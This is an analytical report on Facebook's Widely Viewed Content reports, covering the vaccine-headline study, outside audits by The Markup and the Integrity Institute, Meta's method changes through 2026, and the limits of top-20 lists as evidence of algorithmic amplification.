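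The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely. Separate raters scored the headlines on qualities such as how surprising, plausible or familiar they were. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. Once the researchers accounted for that, the effect did not differ significantly between true and false headlines, or between mainstream and low-quality sites.

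The team then extended its analysis from 130 headlines to popular vaccine-related links on Facebook. It used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links, each with more than 100 public shares. Facebook had provided exposure figures in a data set for academics called Social Science One. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the links received 2.7 billion views, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, were of links that fact-checkers had flagged.

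The Tribune story had the highest viewing figure, 54.9 million. MIT Sloan describes the data as counting the users who saw each link, so this figure is comparable with the 53.8 million content viewers in the withheld edition. The two figures are close, but both came from Facebook, so neither is an independent check on the other.

Flagged links received 8.7 million views, or about 0.037 for each of Facebook's 233 million American users. Multiplying that by the 1.5 points from the first experiment gives a drop of roughly 0.06 points per user. The researchers estimated 0.05, using a separate prediction for each link. For unflagged vaccine-skeptical links, they estimated a drop of 2.28 points, according to *Study*, a summary from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. Dividing 2.28 by 0.05 gives the study's best-known result, that the unflagged content had about 46 times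 the effect.

The gap comes entirely from exposure. A flagged link did more damage per view, so the unflagged ones must have had more than 46 times as many views, or more than 400 million. The Tribune story alone had over six times the views of all the flagged links combined. It would have done more damage than they did even if its headline had been only a fifth as persuasive as theirs.

Allen also estimated that about 3 million more people might have gotten vaccinated if they had not seen the vaccine-skeptical content, a figure that Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) reports as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It is less reliable than the 46-fold ratio. A drop of 2.28 points among 233 million people would be 5.3 million changed intentions, so the estimate presumably allows for people who don't act on what they tell a survey. It also depends on how closely the survey resembles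 Feed. Participants were asked to look at a headline and then answer questions about it, while a person scrolling may barely notice it. If the effect fades, or if the tenth alarming headline influences people less than the first, the estimate is too high. Errors like these would affect both kinds of content, so they would distort the ratio less.

Most people on social media never click through to articles, so it is less of a problem that the study tested headlines instead of whole articles. The researchers called their total a lower bound because the data left out videos, photos and text posts, but that holds only if the predicted effects per view are about right.

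*Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) cites the study as evidence that exposure to vaccine-skeptical content causes hesitancy, but notes that the study extrapolates from experiments on headlines. The 2024 paper instead combines the locations of antivaccine tweets with county records of cases and vaccinations in a model of the epidemic, so its data include people's behavior as well as what they saw.

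Fact-checking may still have been useful. The Science paper suggests that flagged links had few views partly because Facebook had pushed them down in Feed, and that their share might otherwise have been larger. But removing more false posts would not have affected the Tribune story, and if the estimates are even roughly right, the millions of posts that Facebook boasted of removing were a poor measure of its overall effect on vaccination.

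Rand advised editors to ask whether a headline is likely to give people a false impression, as well as whether it is false. In *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?*, Kristen Panthagani, a physician writing for Your Local Epidemiologist, opposed having platforms downrank such stories. When millions of people receive a vaccine, some will die soon afterwards by coincidence. But vaccines do cause rare deaths, and Panthagani could think of no faster way to lose the public's trust than suppressing true reports of them. Panthagani proposed warning people about coincidental deaths in advance and putting a note with context beside any article that goes viral. In January 2021, a note on Michael's death could have said only that such cases were rare and that nobody yet knew the cause, but people would have seen it with the headline instead of in an update three months later.

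## Outside checks and later reports, 2021 to 2026

In early November 2021, Facebook published its edition covering July to September, and this time a newsroom had its own feed data to compare with it. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, paid a national panel of Facebook users to share their feeds automatically in a project called Citizen Browser, and had data from 1,315 panelists for the same three months.

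### The Markup's count of repeat showings

The Markup first ranked web domains by Facebook's method, the number of people who saw at least one link to each. Nineteen of Facebook's top 20 domains appeared in the panel's top 39. PayPal ranked 189th, probably because people share payment links in private posts, which the panel's software did not collect. The order matched less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.41 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match). The Markup called that very strong, which overstates it, but only about 1% of randomly shuffled lists matched Facebook's order as closely.

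It then ranked the domains by impressions, counting every showing. YouTube and Instagram stayed on top, followed by NPR, The New York Times, The Washington Post, Amazon, CNN and NBC News. The Daily Wire, Ben Shapiro's conservative site, rose 135 places to 9th, and The Western Journal, also conservative, rose 196 places to 13th. MSNBC gained 52 places and Fox News 34, while Twitter fell 14.

The order changes because some sites reach the same people repeatedly. Links to Twitter reached 784 panelists and appeared 4,251 times, or about five times each. The Western Journal ranked below PayPal by viewers, so it reached no more than PayPal's 130 panelists, yet its links appeared 5,205 times, or at least 40 times per person. In the most extreme case The Markup described, articles from the right-wing outlet Newsmax appeared 1,065 times in the feed of a woman in New Mexico, who counts only once in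 a ranking by viewers. At the panel's average rate of collection, those articles would be about one in nine of the posts gathered from her feed.

The exact positions are less certain than the general effect. The software opened Facebook two or three times a day and saved the top 40 or so posts, whether or not the panelist would have scrolled that far. A few devoted followers can also raise a site's rank considerably, and The Western Journal's 13th place depended on at most 130 people. The comparison with Facebook's list doesn't confirm the exact positions, because it tested only the ranking by viewers, and Facebook has never published a top 20 by impressions.

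Five of the top eight domains on the list were mainstream news organisations, so partisan sites did not dominate it. The Markup's figures support its claim that sensational sites did as well as many mainstream ones, and often better.

Meta did not dispute the analysis and declined to answer specific questions about it. Its spokesperson Ariana Anthony said the report was meant to show what the most people see, "not the content that is posted most frequently". That is a fair point, since a site that posts all day will collect impressions even if the ranking does not favour it. But Facebook uses total views whenever it says how small a share of Feed something makes up, and it encourages advertisers to think about how often each person sees a message. Anthony did not directly say whether Meta would release total views for links, and the top-20 lists still rank by viewers alone.

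### Copied posts and spam networks

Other outsiders accepted the lists as accurate and looked into what was on them. In August 2021, the technology newsletter Platformer traced the origins of the most-viewed posts in the second-quarter edition. Of the 19 posts still visible, 15 had appeared elsewhere first and four seemed original, so the headline, *All the most popular posts on Facebook are plagiarized*, slightly overstated the result. A Ghanaian rapper had tweeted the jumble of letters two weeks before the motivational speaker posted the version that topped the list. The comedian Steve Harvey had asked about sugar on spaghetti less than a week before the Facebook post that reached 58.6 million people.

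Facebook told Platformer that reposting doesn't break its rules unless the poster deceives people, for instance about who they are or where they live. Platformer was worried because Russia's Internet Research Agency had built audiences with similar harmless bait before the 2016 election and then moved on to divisive memes, though it acknowledged that Facebook had since made this much harder.

The Integrity Institute, a think tank whose members have worked on such problems inside social media companies, turned this kind of checking into a regular audit. It checked the top 20 links and top 20 posts from each edition against three criteria set out in its *Widely Viewed Content Dashboard* (2022): whether it could find a named person or business behind the account, whether the account had made the content itself, and whether the same operator was pushing near-identical material through several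 Pages or Groups under different names. An item that did badly on any one of these failed. The Daily Dot reported that most of the top posts of 2021 failed, and that the Institute saw quality fall over the year.

The check is better understood as a measure of how little a reader could find out about where a post came from than as a measure of harm. A harmless joke copied by an anonymous account fails just as a scam does.

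The top content looked worse on more serious measures in the second quarter of 2022. In *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022*, Jeff Allen found that 67.5% of it failed the check and that 17.5%, or seven items out of 40, broke Facebook's rules. Most of the seven violated the policy on inauthentic behavior, which covers networks that mislead people about who is behind them. Two of the 20 links, or 10%, involved misinformation, though with so few links, each one changes that figure by five percentage points.

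One of the two links closely resembles the case of the Florida doctor. It led to an article on the site BioSpace about a study connecting sudden infant death syndrome with low levels of an enzyme. The article was accurate, but its first headline overstated the findings, and people shared it with the claim that researchers had found the cause. One such post had more than 22,000 shares, while BioSpace's own post about the article drew a total of 13 reactions, comments and shares. Jeff Allen counted the link as misinformation because of how it had spread, though a count of only false articles would have excluded it. By his standard, the Chicago Tribune story might well have counted as misinformation in early 2021.

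The audits did lead Meta to act. The domain alltrendytees.com was among the most viewed in the first quarter of 2022, with more than 33 million views. Meta said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that it investigated the site after the Institute flagged it, linked it to an e-commerce firm based in Bangladesh, and blocked it. In *Widely Viewed Content Report, First Quarter 2022*, Stepanov (2022) also promised to disclose more about removed content, after critics complained that the previous edition revealed too little.

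The fourth most viewed link in the United States in the same edition led to a video of a panel discussion held by a US senator. One of Facebook's fact-checkers had rated the video false. Stepanov wrote that Facebook had added a warning screen and reduced the link's distribution, and that it would probably have reached more people otherwise. That is plausible, but Meta did not estimate how many more.

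Meta responded mainly by changing Feed. *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022* (Stepanov, 2022) listed stronger measures against viral engagement bait (posts written to provoke comments and shares), a rule to stop such posts appearing one after another, and better detection of posts with unrelated links. The company said that no item in that quarter's top lists broke its rules. The Wall Street Journal reported on the internal discussions, and the Integrity Institute's *Analyses of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Reports* quotes the company's internal verdict as "no low quality content".

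The Integrity Institute disagreed. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report Still Shows a Platform Full of Suspicious ...* (2022), it found that most of the top content still failed its check, with less copying but more use of spam networks. Its *Our analysis of Facebook's WVC Report for Q3 2022* (2022) described what was probably a scheme to make money by hiding an article crammed with ads behind a clean one. It also found that the people behind an earlier inauthentic network were rebuilding it with hacked accounts. The news site Insider held ten of the top 20 link positions, mostly with thin summaries of stories that had already gone viral elsewhere.

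This disagreement is partly about definitions, since a thin summary from a known publisher breaks no rule. Definitions explain less of the disagreement over the advertising scheme, because the Institute thought the scheme probably did break a rule.

Queen Elizabeth II died on 8 September 2022, but no story about her death made the top 20. Pixel Envy suggested that the volume of coverage had split the audience among many links. If so, a ranking of single web addresses can miss the biggest news event of a quarter. The doctor's story ranked first in early 2021 partly because so much of its audience went to one newspaper's version.

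### Changes in how Facebook counts links

Meta keeps a dated list of changes to the report's method. The list begins in November 2021, so it does not include the fixes Andy Stone mentioned that August. Its first entry describes a bug that sometimes made the software treat email addresses as links, which may have inflated the figures for email providers in the earlier reports. Stone was probably referring to a different bug, since this one still affected the edition Facebook chose to publish.

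Facebook made the most important change in 2022, when it dropped the counting rule that had put Chris Jacke's link at the top of the list. Academics and civil society groups had told Meta that the data would be more meaningful if it included only links with a preview, the box showing the linked page's headline or picture. The edition covering January to March 2022 gave the lists under both rules, and later editions use only the new one.

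The new rule better identifies links that people could have noticed. It also means the 2021 and 2023 figures are not directly comparable, because a domain's reported audience can fall between those years even if no one saw less of it.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The report came out every quarter until the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that it would move to twice a year, to match the timing of reports that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), released on 19 March, included the edition on the last quarter of 2025. The next release, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), covered the first half of 2026 with a separate list for each quarter, and was still the latest in early December. Outsiders now wait longer for some lists. On this schedule, a link that spreads in January won't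 appear in a published list until the second half of the year.

The lists still stop at 20 entries and cover only the United States. Meta says in its guide that it reviews the data internally, that no external party has analysed the report, and that it is considering how to arrange outside validation. It also notes there that AI-generated content may appear among the posts, a line it seems to have added in May 2025, but the tables have no column identifying those posts.

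What people see in Feed has changed a great deal since the first published edition. The table uses April to June figures for each year unless it gives another period.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Views of posts from friends | 57% | 20.2% |
| Views of posts from Groups | 19.3% | 14.6% |
| Views of posts from followed Pages | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Views of recommended posts from unconnected sources | 10.7% (October to December) | 36.6% |
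| Views of posts with links (not like for like) | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Most-viewed Page | UNICEF, 153.2 million viewers | David J Harris Jr., 139.4 million viewers |
| Most-viewed post | More than 80 million viewers | 38.9 million viewers |

The 10.7% comes from The Cryptonomist's *Meta* (2022), and the 2026 figures come from Meta. Recommended posts gained their share of views mostly from friends' posts. In 2026, a further 13.8% of views had no clear source, up from 2.5% at the end of 2021. Meta labels these views "other" and attributes them to less common products, such as Events, and to logging discrepancies.

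The fall in posts with links overstates the decline in how often people saw links, because the 2021 figure dates from before the preview rule. The two editions don't show how much of the fall comes from the rule. Under the same rule, the share fell from 1.3% in the first quarter of 2026 to 1.1% in the second.

The list of Pages doesn't depend on the link rule, and it has changed greatly. In 2021 the leaders included UNICEF, a recipe Page and a Page of animal stories. In the second quarter of 2026, Harris, a conservative commentator, came first, followed by Fox News, the New York Post, ABC News and NBC News. Two more conservative Pages, The Hodgetwins and Terrence K Williams, were sixth and seventh. The left-wing Page The Other 98% was 11th, and Newsmax was 14th. Fox News had 133.7 million viewers, up from 81.7 million in the first quarter of 2021.

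This is the kind of list that Facebook began the series to refute, and it ranks by reach, the measure Facebook preferred. But the positions are volatile, and Harris had not been in the top 20 the previous quarter. The edition also doesn't show which posts brought a Page its audience or whether they were political. Short videos may account for some of that audience. Stepanov (2022), in *Widely Viewed Content Report, Fourth Quarter 2021*, noted that Reels, Facebook's short videos, first appeared in that edition, and a Reel counts as viewed even if nobody watches it to the end.

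News organisations now reach people mainly through posts without links. Fox News had the second most-viewed Page in the spring of 2026, but its website was not among the top 20 domains. A story like the one about the doctor could now spread as a video or a picture of a headline and never appear in the list of links.

Meta had loosened its moderation in the meantime. In January 2025 it replaced its fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system that lets users add corrections, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). The newspaper wrote that many saw this as an attempt to appease the new Trump administration. Meta described its January measures as steps "to allow more speech". Social Media Today reviewed the edition for April to June 2025 and found no major shifts in what people were seeing. The political Pages rose to the top of the list a year later. Meta gives no reason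 for this in its 2026 editions, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the policy was responsible.

The end of fact-checking affects research. The Science study of vaccine links depended on flags from Facebook's fact-checkers, and American posts no longer receive those ratings.

In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool Kevin Roose had used to make the daily lists that started the argument. Meta replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which is open to academic and nonprofit researchers who apply. Most reporters at commercial news outlets don't qualify, so a columnist could not easily produce a similar daily list today.

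### Why a top-20 list cannot show amplification

Jeff Allen treated the lists as evidence that Facebook's algorithms amplify spam. Allen argued that some spam will get past any filter, but that its presence among the most-viewed content shows that the ranking system spread it further. The lists can't establish this, because they include no comparison with another ranking system.

Suppose links to a partisan site make up 1% of what people see in Feed. The ranking system is halving the site's exposure if a chronological feed would have made them 2%, and doubling it if a chronological feed would have made them half a percent. The site has the same place in the top 20 either way. Switching between engagement, viewers and impressions doesn't show which is happening, because all three measure the same feed. The Daily Wire's 9th place in The Markup's list could be due to the ranking system, to frequent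 posting, or to followers who had asked to see it.

Allen proposed an alternative ranking based on PageRank, the formula on which Google built its search engine. PageRank scores a page by the links that point to it from other pages. In the Institute's adapted version, the sources of original and transparent content scored high, and nearly all of the inauthentic content came from low-scoring sources. That suggests PageRank could help Facebook spot poor sources, but the test covered only items that had already reached the top, so it doesn't show what would have replaced them.

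The Institute's separate project on misinformation, which Allen describes in *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, does have a baseline. According to press coverage quoted in ArnoldIT's *Will the Musker Keep Amplification in Mind?* (2022), the researchers compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with other posts from the same accounts. This adjusts for differences in follower counts. The initial report found that a "well-crafted lie" gets more engagement than typical truthful content. But people might react more strongly to a lie under any ranking system, so the method can't separate that reaction from the effect of extra distribution.

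A better comparison is Facebook's 2018 change to its Feed ranking, which favoured what the company called meaningful social interactions. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents about the result. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it brought comments and reactions, according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). They also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which he said had been growing for decades. That may be true, but the researchers' findings were about what people posted and what succeeded on Facebook.

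Even so, other things besides the ranking changed in 2018. The cleanest test is to randomly assign users to different rankings over the same weeks and compare what appears in their feeds. That requires access to Feed itself, and longer lists would not be a substitute.

The lists cover very little of Feed, which is Meta's own reason for caution about them. In the second quarter of 2026, the top 20 posts accounted for about 0.03% of all views, the top links for 0.003%, the top domains for about 0.3% and the top Pages for about 1.6%. Meta writes that Feed is so personalised that different people seldom see the same content. This is a good reason not to conclude from seven rule-breaking items out of 40 that a sixth of Feed breaks the rules. It applies equally to Facebook's use of the first published edition, because a top 20 full of recipes and word puzzles is almost no evidence about the rest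 of the views in Feed.
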